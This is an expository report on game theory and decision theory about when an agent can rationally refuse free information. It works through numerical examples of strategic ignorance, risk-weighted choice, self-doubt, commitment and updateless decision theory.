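An agent that can't bind itself to stay ignorant may be able to rely on the effort that finding out would take. *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information* (Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara, 2023) describes a home buyer who tells the seller that she won't come and look if the price is too high. The seller can believe her if looking takes enough effort.

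A simple example, with figures made up for this report, shows how a higher cost can help. An antique is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to a buyer, and an expert can tell her which for a fee. The seller, who has no use for the antique, names a price, and the buyer then decides whether to consult the expert.

| Expert's fee | Prices at which she consults the expert | Seller's best price | Buyer's expected gain |
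|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Between 40 and 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | Between 4 and 96 | Just under 96 | Almost nothing |

When the fee is 20, she would walk away from a price above 60 without consulting anyone. At a price between 40 and 60, she would consult the expert first and buy only half the time, so the seller would earn less than 30 on average. He earns more by asking 40, because she then buys without checking. When the fee is 2, she will check even if the price is very high, so the seller asks for almost 96 and sells half the time. A fee above 25 would not help her either, because she would never pay it and the seller could ask 50, the antique's average value.

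Liu and colleagues analyze a buyer who can also design the test. If the object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to her and testing is free, the best visible test leads the seller to charge 0.187. If she can promise not to look whenever the price is above her average value of 0.5, a different test lowers the price to 0.159. If she can commit to look when the price takes some values but cannot commit not to look when it takes others, a more expensive test never lowers her expected gain and can raise it.

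Cheap sensors and quick searches can therefore take away an agent's means of avoiding strategic harm, because an agent that could easily find something out at any moment will have trouble persuading others that it won't.

### How often does knowledge do harm?

Sasaki (1997), in *Ignorance as a Commitment Device*, argues that information can be harmful beyond carefully chosen examples. He shows that when others can observe that a player has acquired information, even free information can lower the player's payoff under a broad class of conditions. He concludes that excess information is "almost always hurtful", and even recommends limits on what officials disclose to a group whose interests they want to protect.

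The argument applies only when others can observe the learning and the information is in some way excessive. It can't cover every observable signal in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Seeing the other's move therefore changes nobody's choice and does no harm, even if all the payoffs change slightly.

Bertschinger and colleagues conclude even more broadly that practically every game can be changed in some way that gives a player more information but a lower payoff. They describe a game by a set of adjustable numbers, such as a signal's error rates, and ask how small changes in those numbers affect the player's equilibrium payoff and the amount of information she has. They mostly measure information by mutual information, the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty.

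Information and payoff each have a direction of steepest increase, like height on a hillside. Some small step will raise the information and lower the payoff unless the two directions are exactly the same, and another will raise both unless they are exactly opposite. With two or more numbers to adjust, the directions are almost never the same or opposite by chance, so a typical game allows both harmful and helpful increases in information.

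This holds in zero-sum games and even for one person deciding alone, so the harm need not be strategic. In a decision problem that Bertschinger and colleagues use, a safe act yields 0, while a risky act yields 1 in a good state and −2 in a bad one, and the states are equally likely. Suppose a cautious test gives false good news in 10 percent of bad cases and misses 30 percent of good ones. An eager test gives false good news in 30 percent of bad cases but misses only 5 percent of good ones. The eager test carries more information, 0.37 bits compared with 0.30. But following it yields only 0.175 on average, compared with 0.25 for the cautious test, because acting on false good news loses 2, while missing a good state forgoes only 1.

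Replacing the cautious test with the eager one increases the information and lowers the payoff. This doesn't contradict Good or Blackwell, because the person has swapped one test for another rather than just removing noise from the first. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that harmful changes exist almost everywhere, but don't determine what fraction of changes are harmful.

For the smallest games, we can work out how often a visible look does harm. Ann and Bob have two acts each, and all eight payoffs are drawn independently at random from the same continuous distribution. We compare Ann's payoff when neither player can see the other's move with her payoff when she sees Bob's move first and he knows it. An act is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does.

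| Type of game | Share of all games | Looking hurts Ann | Looking helps Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has a dominant act | 1/2 | Never | Never |
| Only Bob has a dominant act | 1/4 | In 1/12 of them | In 1/12 of them |
| Neither has a dominant act | 1/4 | In 1/6 of them | In 5/6 of them |

If Ann has a dominant act, she will choose it whatever she sees, and Bob knows that. If only Bob has a dominant act, he usually sticks to it. But in a sixth of these games he does better to switch because he can count on Ann to respond, as happens in Bagwell's game. Ann is as likely to gain from the switch as to lose. In some games, including Chicken, neither player has a dominant act.

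Overall, when Bob knows that Ann can see him, looking hurts her in about 6 percent of games, helps her in about 23 percent, and makes no difference in the rest. These figures assume that where neither player has a dominant act, both would randomize if neither could see. Some of these games also have equilibria without randomizing, and if the players would have settled on one of those, looking could hurt Ann in anywhere from about 4 to 10 percent of games overall. Real interactions are not random draws, and haggling and threats may resemble Chicken far more often than randomly drawn games do.

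### Choosing what not to know takes knowledge

A reason to stay ignorant usually applies to one fact, one counterpart and one interaction. Ann is better off not seeing Bob's move, but to realize this she must know what he stands to gain by going straight and whether he can tell where she is looking. Taneva and Wiseman mention a model in which a firm gains by not knowing future demand, because the uncertainty leads its rival to produce less. This works only if the rival is more risk-averse than the firm, so the firm must know something about its rival's attitude to risk.

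The auction for internet service shows how much such knowledge can be worth. Suppose there is an even chance that the large company is desperate for the contract and will bid low whatever happens. If the small company reads the report, it gets 1 against either kind of rival. If it visibly refuses, it gets 2 against an ordinary rival and 0 against a desperate one, which also averages 1. If it first learns which kind of rival it faces, it can refuse the report against an ordinary rival and read it against a desperate one, for an average of 1.5. Information about the rival is therefore worth 0.5. It would be worth nothing if the small company had to read the report or had to refuse it, so the option to refuse gives the company a reason to seek information about its rival.

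More elaborate ways of staying ignorant require more knowledge. A buyer who wants to use the vague test has to know how likely each possible value is, because the best test depends on the whole distribution. In an example from Taneva and Wiseman, players would choose to learn everything about an investment rather than nothing, but would refuse a signal that someone had designed for her own purposes to reveal only some of the facts.

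Staying ignorant can also require taking in other information. *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (2026) describes a voter who worries that her future self will look up irrelevant facts and be confused by them. She may do better to take in some irrelevant information now, in a controlled way, so that a later search can add less. If she avoided all such facts, her future self would have plenty to search for.

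This extra demand is often modest. Someone who never opens letters from a known blackmailer needs only to recognize the handwriting, and Schelling's motorist needs only to know where the policeman is standing in order to look the other way. Studying a counterpart can itself have a strategic effect if the counterpart notices, so an agent may have reason to avoid that inquiry too.

Sometimes an agent can't identify the fact to avoid without learning most of it. The owner of a painting may refuse a free test because she already suspects it is a copy. A buyer who notices her refusal can guess why, and her ignorance then gives her little protection. Taneva and Wiseman's model excludes such cases because its players have no private information when they decide whether to look.

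## Do other theories of rational choice give wider reasons to refuse information?

An agent with nobody around to react to it can still have reason to refuse free information, because Good's theorem rests on several assumptions that have nothing to do with other people. The agent might dislike knowing, give extra weight to bad outcomes, or distrust its own later judgment. Because these reasons don't require another party, they could apply to many more subjects than strategic ignorance does. They could also be easier to lose, since an agent that can examine and change its own reasoning might remove whatever makes the information harmful.

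### A preference for not knowing

The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld give the example of a taxi driver who threatens to reveal the ending of the play his passengers are going to see. Passengers who want to be surprised have good reason to pay him to keep quiet. Good's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about knowing something for its own sake, but these passengers would rather not know the ending.

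This kind of reason covers only the facts that an agent minds knowing, and here it lasts only until the show ends. An agent that could rewrite its own preferences would probably keep this preference, because a spoiled evening is a loss by its present preferences.

Even so, the passengers may want the ending to influence what they do. A friend who has seen the play could tell them whether to bother going. Ahmed and Salow generalize this idea into a principle they offer as a replacement for Good's theorem. It says that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of one metal and a different bet otherwise. The principle holds because one of the available programs does the same thing whatever the answer, so the agent loses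 no options. An agent can therefore have a reason not to know something and still want a machine or a helper to find it out.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational choice for people who care about risk in a way that expected utility doesn't capture. In her theory, an act's value is the utility of its worst possible outcome, plus each step up in utility to the next better outcome multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak applies a risk function to that probability, and the usual example is squaring it. With squaring, a 50 percent chance of 10 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

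Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the motive with a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1,000, a 10 percent chance of $2,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2,000 to an 11 percent chance of $1,000. No way of assigning utilities to money makes both preferences maximize expected utility. With squared probabilities, and each dollar worth one unit, the certain $1,000 scores 1,000 and the lottery 990.1, while the 10 percent chance of $2,000 scores 20 and the 11 percent chance of $1,000 scores 12.1, so both preferences make sense. But anyone who has both preferences will want to avoid some free information before one of the two choices.

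The philosophers David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright used Buchak's theory to argue that members of privileged groups might rationally avoid learning about their privilege. Yong gives an example in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*. John, a white man on a train, sees a passenger called Al shouting racial slurs at a woman. John cares about her, so leaving has a utility of −50. If he intervenes, he may stop the abuse, for a utility of 0, or Al may turn on him too, for −250. The chance that Al turns on John is 0.1 if Al is biased in favor of white people and 0.5 if he is not. John thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Al has this bias. He can find out before he decides, and finding out does not itself lower any of these utilities.

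| | Chance of −250 | Chance of −50 | Chance of 0 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without finding out | 0 | 1 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Intervene without finding out | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 | −105 | −165.9 |
| Find out, and intervene only if Al is biased | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −45 | −56.3 |

The last figure comes from squaring the chance of doing at least as well as −50, which is 0.98, and the chance of reaching 0, which is 0.18:

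−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −56.3

Finding out is worth 5 to John by expected utility, but it makes him 6.3 worse off by risk-weighted utility, so he prefers not to know. He could find out and then leave anyway, but he can predict that he would intervene if he learned that Al is biased, because intervening would then score −250 + (0.9² × 250) = −47.5, compared with −50 for leaving. His judgment changes because the theory squares the probability of the good outcome. Before he finds out, that outcome has an 18 percent chance and gets a weight of about 3 percent. Once he knows that Al is biased, it has a 90 percent chance and gets a weight of 81 percent.

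Yong accepts the calculation but shows that small changes to the example reverse the result. If John comes across the information at home and thinks there is a one-half chance that he will ever witness such a scene, finding out scores −36.6 and not finding out scores −37.5, so he prefers to find out. He wants the information whenever that chance is below about 0.61. If he starts out thinking that Al is as likely to be biased as not, the threshold rises to about 0.73. If he is less averse to risk, raising probabilities to the power 1.1 instead of squaring them, finding out scores about −46.8 and he wants to know even when he is already on the train. Yong concludes that agents of Buchak's kind avoid information only in narrow circumstances.

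The probability of needing a fact matters most in a wide search, because an agent that gathers knowledge with no particular decision in view will usually think it unlikely to need any given fact. In John's case, a cautious agent wants to look when it thinks it is unlikely to need the fact. Caution also never justifies refusing information that would settle everything relevant to a decision, because the agent would then get the best available outcome in every possible situation. An agent with better instruments will therefore have reason to refuse information in fewer cases.

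Buchak suggested that someone who refuses evidence out of caution might still be making a mistake as an inquirer, whose aim is to have accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that a cautious inquirer can also have reason to refuse evidence. Suppose an agent is 65 percent confident of something, and a free test will move its confidence to either 70 or 60 percent, possibly away from the truth. If the agent squares probabilities and cares only about how accurate this belief is, it does better by skipping the test, on any measure of accuracy that meets a few plausible conditions. So caution can restrain even an agent that values accurate beliefs for their own sake, though the evidence in Campbell-Moore and Salow's examples is weak.

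A cautious agent that can change itself to stick to its plans can keep its attitude to risk and stop refusing information. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that Good's result holds again if the agent follows the plan that looked best at the start. John, for example, could resolve to leave no matter what he learned, and the information would then do him no harm. The agent also has a motive to make this change because, as Ahmed and Salow point out, a cunning bookmaker could otherwise charge it a dollar for keeping information from it. Some defenders of Allais's pair of preferences reply that no such bookmakers exist.

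### Preferences that change over time

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person deciding whether to consume something that affects her future welfare. She can learn how large the effect is without effort or expense, but her preferences shift as consumption gets closer. Carrillo and Mariotti show that she may stop learning before she knows the size of the effect if she can't commit to what she will later consume and learn.

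For example, suppose a treat tomorrow will give her 4 units of pleasure and later do her either 6 or 14 units of harm, with equal probability. Today she gives pleasure and harm equal weight, so she wants to skip the treat in either case. Tomorrow, when the pleasure is immediate, she will count the later harm at only half its size. If she knows only that the harm averages 10, she will count it as 5 and abstain. If she has learned that it is 6, she will count it as 3 and indulge, which leaves her 2 units worse off by today's standards. If she has learned that it is 14, she will count it as 7 and abstain. Finding out therefore leaves her 1 unit worse off on average.

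Her later self has much the same role as Bob did in Chicken, because it uses the information in a way she doesn't want. Carrillo and Mariotti find that all her successive selves are better off in every equilibrium where she stops learning early than in the one where she learns everything.

This reason covers only facts that would give a later self an excuse. If the harm might be less than 4, today's self could want the treat, and finding out could benefit her. An agent that can modify itself probably wouldn't keep the trait for long, because today's self wants tomorrow's self to weigh harm as she does now. Even without changing her preferences, she could safely learn everything if she could bind herself to abstain.

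### Choices that serve as evidence

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, even if the act has no influence on the relevant facts. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Under evidential theory, the agent should take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

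Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. Once the agent has seen inside, its choice gives it no more evidence about the contents, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that looks can expect about $11,000, and one that pays not to look can expect about $990,000. But Isaacs and Levinstein say the agent would rather commit in advance to taking only the opaque box and save the dollar.

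In their main example, no later decision depends on the information. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes red with 90 percent probability if they are going to torture him and 10 percent if they are not. Otherwise it flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is certain that he will always make the same choice.

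If he doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 percent sure that he faces torture. Paying would make him less sure on seeing red, because the light may then be a rigged one. Under evidential theory, he should pay, even though his dollar only buys a less informative signal. Isaacs and Levinstein regard this as a flaw in the theory. They also acknowledge that the argument fails on one disputed view of what a person can learn after losing track of time.

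Evidential theory gives a reason to refuse information only when an agent's choice is evidence about something it can't influence, as may happen with predictors, copies or lost memories. It therefore gives no reason to refuse most scientific and practical knowledge. An agent able to fix its policy early enough would drop the habit in both examples. Before any light has flashed, the prisoner's chance of torture is one half whether or not he plans to pay, so planning to pay only loses him money.

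### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Good's theorem also assumes that an agent can tell exactly what it has observed. In Ahmed and Salow's example of the unmarked clock, a single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and she will lose. If the hand points to an even number, she will bet on odd and lose again. Without looking, she would have made neither bet.

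She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know that 52, 53 and 54 are exactly the positions her glance didn't rule out. If she did, she could work out that the hand was at 53. The problem disappears if she gives each of the two neighboring positions a probability of no more than one quarter. An agent that records its sensor readings exactly should also avoid the problem, since it can tell one reading from another even if each is weak evidence of where the hand is.

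Doubt about how one will respond to the evidence is harder to escape. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize, that is, revise its beliefs as the rules of probability prescribe. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that nobody should be certain of this. People know that they are prone to well-documented errors, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. Even an agent that always conditionalizes might have good reason to doubt that it will.

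In his simplest example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She can also decline, which is the sensible choice. Seeing the first toss can't help her. But there is a probability ε that it will make her fall for the gambler's fallacy. If it does, she will become confident that the other side is due and make a bet that loses 50 cents on average. Looking therefore costs her an average of ε/2 dollars, however small ε is.

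The information can also be useful. Suppose instead that the coin may be biased in either direction, so that after seeing one side come up, Ann should think there is a 2/3 chance of the same side again. She can now make a small bet, a large bet or none. She worries that she might overreact and become 95 percent sure. (Neth uses 90 percent, but at exactly that figure the two bets tie.)

| Bet on the side that came up first | If right | If wrong | Average at the correct 2/3 | Average as it seems to her at 95 percent |
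|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | +1 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.90 |
| Large | +2 | −10 | −2 | +1.40 |

If she reasons correctly, looking gains her 1/3. If she overreacts, she makes the large bet and loses 2 on average. She should refuse to look if the probability of overreacting is more than 1/7.

Neth proves that for every agent with any doubt of this kind, there is some decision in which free information has negative value. He assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. On the same assumption, doubt can never make information more valuable. Both results hold whatever the doubt is about. For example, an agent might trust itself to conditionalize without error but be unsure whether conditionalizing is the right way to learn.

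Doubt like this could arise about any subject, so it may be the widest of these exceptions. But the theorem proves only that a harmful decision exists for each doubtful agent. Neth finds one by constructing a bet that is worth taking at the mistaken level of confidence but not at the correct one. Few bets meet that condition when the two levels are close together. Ann's overreaction, for example, would be harmless if it took her confidence only to 85 percent, because she would still choose the small bet.

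Neth suggests that doubt explains some sensible habits, such as grading papers without knowing who wrote them or not checking one's investments every day. It could also justify refusing to listen to a manipulative person, even one who says only true things. The agent would then have reason to avoid that source, but could still look for the same facts elsewhere.

An agent can also work around its doubts. Before the first toss, Ann could tell a friend to make the small bet on whichever side comes up. She would then gain 1/3 on average, however much looking might have confused her. This requires her to decide in advance what to do after each possible observation. She can do that for a coin toss, but an agent searching a library can't list everything it might find. Doubt is therefore a stronger reason to refuse information when the search is open-ended.

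An agent that can correct its own reasoning could test itself on questions with known answers and fix the errors it found. It could never remove all doubt about its reasoning, since the tests might miss some errors and each fix might introduce new ones. But it could make the doubt very small, and a small doubt justifies refusing information only when a mistake would do far more harm than the information would do good. If Ann's chance of overreacting were 1 in 1,000, she would have reason not to look only if overreacting would harm her about 1,000 times as much as the information could help her.

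## Can a commitment made in advance do the work of ignorance?

Several of the last section's reasons for refusing information disappear if the agent can fix its plan first and keep to it, and so do most strategic reasons. Ann loses by seeing Bob's move in Chicken because he can count on her to swerve when he goes straight. If he knew that she would go straight whatever she saw, seeing his move would not harm her.

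### The constant-policy argument

A commitment is a binding choice of future conduct that others can recognize. Suppose an agent can commit to any policy, others know the policy before they act, and nothing else about the agent affects what they do. Then free information can't lower the agent's expected utility, even if everyone can see that the agent has it.

1. Without the signal, the agent commits to an act, or to choosing among acts with fixed probabilities, and others give their best response. Call the commitment that works out best for the agent a\*.
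2. With the signal, the agent can commit to doing a\* whatever it observes. This is a constant policy.
3. A constant policy leads to the same conduct as a\* did in every situation. Others respond only to the policy, so they respond as before. (If several responses suit them equally well, assume they pick the same one both times.)
4. The agent can therefore expect at least as much with the signal as without it. Policies that vary with the observation may bring it more.

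Good's proof has a similar step, but there the agent chooses after looking, while a committed agent chooses before looking and can't reconsider. Choosing after looking didn't protect the second of the two competing firms, because its rival could predict that it would cut its output.

In Chicken, Ann does best to commit to going straight. Bob then swerves, so she gets 4 whether or not she can see him.

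The second firm can do even better by committing to a response that depends on the output it sees from its rival. The price in that example was 12 minus the firms' combined output. Suppose the second firm commits to making about 6 units if its rival makes almost nothing, and otherwise to making 12 units, which would drive the price to zero. The rival would then make almost nothing, because it could sell that small amount at a price of about 6 but would earn nothing from selling more.

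| | Cannot see the other's move | Can see it, and the other knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, without commitment | 2 | 1 |
| Ann, with commitment | 4 | 4 |
| Second firm, without commitment | 16 | 9 |
| Second firm, with commitment | 18 | Nearly 36 |

The firm loses 7 by seeing the rival's output if it can't commit in advance, but gains about 18 if it can. A threat to punish high output works only if the firm can tell when the rival's output is high.

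In the table, commitment also does better than ignorance alone. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) cites a general result of this kind by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. If one player can commit to a policy, including a randomized one, and the other sees the policy and responds, the power to commit sometimes helps the first player and never hurts. Together with the constant-policy argument, this means that a player with full power to commit gains nothing from strategic ignorance. But only one side can commit in these examples. If Bob can commit too, each driver may hurry to commit before learning what the other has done, which is called a commitment race.

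### Updateless choice

Making a commitment normally takes foresight. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem that gives the agent no chance to prepare. In a version with a smaller prize, an honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads.

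Paying now loses $100 and gains nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying on heads was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov points out that an agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay, much as Schelling's house buyer binds himself with a bet. Without such a contract, an agent that decides by what it knows after the toss will refuse. It would have been $450 better off, on average, if it had committed to paying before it saw the coin.

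Five months later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first statement of what became updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even when an observation makes another act look better. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure formally. The agent considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input, and calculates

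EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world. M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the function f\* with the highest total, and whenever it receives an input X, it does f\*(X).

In Nesov's problem, the agent pays on heads under f\*. It doesn't need to avoid learning how the coin fell, because it compared the two policies without using that fact. When it sees heads, it learns only which part of the policy to carry out.

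An updateless agent still uses what it sees. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so it says one half at first and four-ninths after a red ball is drawn. An agent that revised its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent behave differently when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens to it in another.

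In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a related theory partly on the ground that information does not harm agents who follow it. Such an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in a predictor's model of it. They discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would take both boxes, and would again pay not to see inside. An agent that follows functional decision theory would leave the $1,000, so it usually finds the million and has no reason to avoid looking.

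Yudkowsky has also claimed that, in general, an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything. Such an agent responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. He allows one exception, when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something. He considers such punishment perverse and thinks anyone who inflicts it should lose by doing so.

Not everyone accepts that paying the $100 is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some defenders of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it brings about, hold that a rational agent's plans and later choices can conflict. But even under causal decision theory, an agent that foresees such problems should bind or modify itself in advance if it can, so the dispute mainly affects agents that had no chance to prepare.

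The best policy also depends on whom the agent expects to meet. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagined a second being that rewards anyone who would refuse the first. If the reward is also $1,000, refusing is the better policy once the chance of meeting the second being exceeds 9/29, or about 31 percent.

### Commitment when someone else has the facts

Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, proves a corresponding result in economics. He studies communication games, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver sees it and then acts. One of his examples can be read as a story about a lender. An applicant knows whether he is weak, middling or strong, and the lender assigns these probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The applicant wants a loan and doesn't care about its size. The lender's payoffs are as follows.

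| | Weak applicant | Middling applicant | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small loan | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| No loan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the lender can commit, she promises a small loan to anyone who admits to being weak and a large loan to everyone else. A weak applicant loses nothing by admitting it, so the lender can expect 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2, or about 1.385. If she can't commit, she will refuse anyone who admits to being weak, because refusing earns her 1 instead of 0.54, so weak applicants have reason to hide it.

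Now suppose she can first run a free credit check whose result is public. A good result lowers the chance that the applicant is weak to 1/12 and a bad one raises it to 5/12. The two results are equally likely, and neither changes the chance that he is middling.

| | Lender expects without the check | Lender expects with the check |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot commit | 1.288 | 1.279 |
| She can commit | 1.385 | 1.385 |

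The top row gives the most she can get without commitment, even if she can choose how clearly she sees the applicant's message. The check makes her slightly worse off. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* explains why such losses occur. The receiver gains from what she learns, but her new beliefs may lead to an equilibrium that is much worse for her.

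Whitmeyer proves that checking can't leave a receiver worse off if she can commit, in any communication game of this kind. The proof is close to the constant-policy argument. Whether a sender will go along with a promised rule depends on his own payoffs, not on how likely the receiver thinks each type of sender is, so every rule available to her before the check is still available after it. She can keep her old rule, as she does in the lending example, and get on average what she would have got without checking, or she can switch if the result suggests a better one.

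Whitmeyer also shows that ignorance can sometimes substitute for commitment. A chief operating officer wants to keep a branch open only if it is viable, and there is a two-thirds chance that it is. The branch manager knows whether it is viable but wants to keep it open either way. He also has to decide whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if the branch is viable. If she sees his decision and acts on it, he will buy the equipment even when the branch is failing. She then learns nothing from his decision, keeps the branch open, and is right two-thirds of the time.

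She could commit to closing the branch only half the times he doesn't invest. He would then be willing to invest only if the branch was viable, and she would be right five-sixths of the time. She can get the same result without commitment by having a middle manager watch him for her and report bad news only half the times he doesn't invest.

Whitmeyer proves that a suitably blurred view is always as good as commitment if the receiver has only two possible acts and cares about the message only for what it reveals. In other games, commitment can achieve more. Suppose a firm wants job applicants to get more education but would rather hire any of them than nobody. It would gain by committing to reject uneducated applicants, but without that commitment it would hire them anyway, however blurred its information.

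### Weaker powers to commit

Most real agents can commit to some things but not others. Conitzer considers a defender with some visible and some hidden security measures. An attacker who watches for long enough learns how often she uses the visible ones, so she can build a reputation for using them that often. He can't see how she uses the hidden ones, so he will assume that she uses them in whatever way suits her best.

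In one of Conitzer's games, the defender has four actions and the attacker has two. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff.

| | Attacker plays A | Attacker plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Defender plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defender plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Defender plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

- If the attacker can't observe her acts, she plays a, which is her best act whatever he does. He plays B, and she gets 2.
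- If he can observe all of them, she commits to playing a and b half the time each. He is then indifferent, and if he plays A, as Conitzer assumes, she averages 6.5.
- If he can tell a or b from c or d, but can't tell a from b or c from d, he will never believe that she plays b. Her best policy is to play a and d half the time each. He mixes his two acts equally, and she averages 3.5.

In Conitzer's model, more power to commit never hurts the defender, but the benefit can come in large jumps. In some games, she gets nearly all of it as soon as the attacker can tell one group of her acts from another, while in others she gets almost none until he can tell all her acts apart. In randomly generated games, most of the benefit came with the first distinction.

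A player who can only partly commit may still need to be ignorant. In another of Conitzer's games, a trusted mediator privately recommends an act to each player. The attacker can check which group the defender's act belongs to, but not which act it is. If the defender doesn't know what the mediator told the attacker, both players do best to follow their recommendations, and she averages 6.33. If she knew, she could raise her average to 10.33 by switching to another act in the same group, which he wouldn't detect. He would expect this and stop following his recommendations, and she would get 1. With full commitment, the attacker would detect any switch, and her knowledge would do no harm.

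A limited power to commit can even be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives an example with two identical firms. If neither can commit, each makes 5/11 of a unit and earns about 0.124. Suppose instead that one firm must first announce whether its output will fall in a low range, above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or outside that range. It would like to announce "outside" and make 5/11, but the rival may then expect it to make only 1/8 and raise its own output accordingly. The firm's best choice outside the low range is then 1/8, and it earns only about 0.024. A firm that expects this will announce the low range instead, make 1/3 and earn about 0.081.

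This example has another equilibrium in which the firm makes 5/11 as usual. Conitzer avoids such losses by assuming that the players settle on whatever is best for the player who commits. The loss also depends on the firm having to make one of the two announcements. Bizzotto and colleagues note that a firm that is free not to commit can always get at least the lowest equilibrium payoff it would have in the game without commitment.

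### Where commitment cannot replace ignorance

The constant-policy argument depends on others knowing the agent's policy. Suppose Bob isn't sure whether Ann has committed to going straight, and expects her to look and respond to his move if she hasn't. Swerving gets him 1 in either case. Going straight gets him 4 if she is uncommitted and 0 if she is committed, so he swerves only if he is more than 75 percent sure of her commitment. If he is less sure, he goes straight, and a committed Ann crashes and gets 0 when she could have had 1 by swerving. Ignorance also works only if Bob can see it, but Ann may find it easier to show him that she is blindfolded than that she is committed.

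How sure others must be depends on the stakes. In the $1,000 version of Nesov's problem, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time.

Others may also have to infer a policy from a few observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the policy that would be best if they knew it exactly can do badly when they have to infer it, and that in some games the advantage of commitment disappears. In Conitzer's four-act game, for example, the defender's best policy leaves the attacker indifferent between A and B. If he judges by an odd number of past moves, half the time he will have seen move a more often than move b. In those cases he will play B, which lowers the defender's average from 6.5 to 3.75. She would do better to play b every time, which he can't misread and which earns her 6.

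An agent may also be unable to keep to its policy. If the rival ignores the second firm's threat and makes 6 units, the second firm earns nothing by flooding the market and 9 by making 3 units. A contract could hold the firm to its threat, but only if the penalty for backing down were more than 9. An updateless agent would need no penalty, though others would have to recognize that it was updateless. Ignorance, by contrast, removes the temptation, since a driver who can't see Bob has nothing to react to.

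Finally, others may respond to the knowledge itself, whatever the agent's policy. A bank clerk could make the combination to the safe useless to a robber by visibly committing never to reveal it, but not if the robber can find it written in the clerk's notebook. Similarly, in Lehrer and Rosenberg's zero-sum game, Ann does worse if both players know which situation they are in than if neither does. If Bob also learns whatever she learns, no commitment can make up the loss, because he can use the information against any policy she chooses.

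Yudkowsky's exception for agents that punish knowledge covers some ordinary people. Responders in Conrads and Irlenbusch's experiment often gave up money to punish a proposer who had knowingly made a bad offer, which left them worse off, as Yudkowsky would predict. A commitment wouldn't have helped the proposer. If he had announced that he would make the offer that was better for himself whatever he learned about its effect on the responder, he would have been declaring the attitude that responders were punishing.

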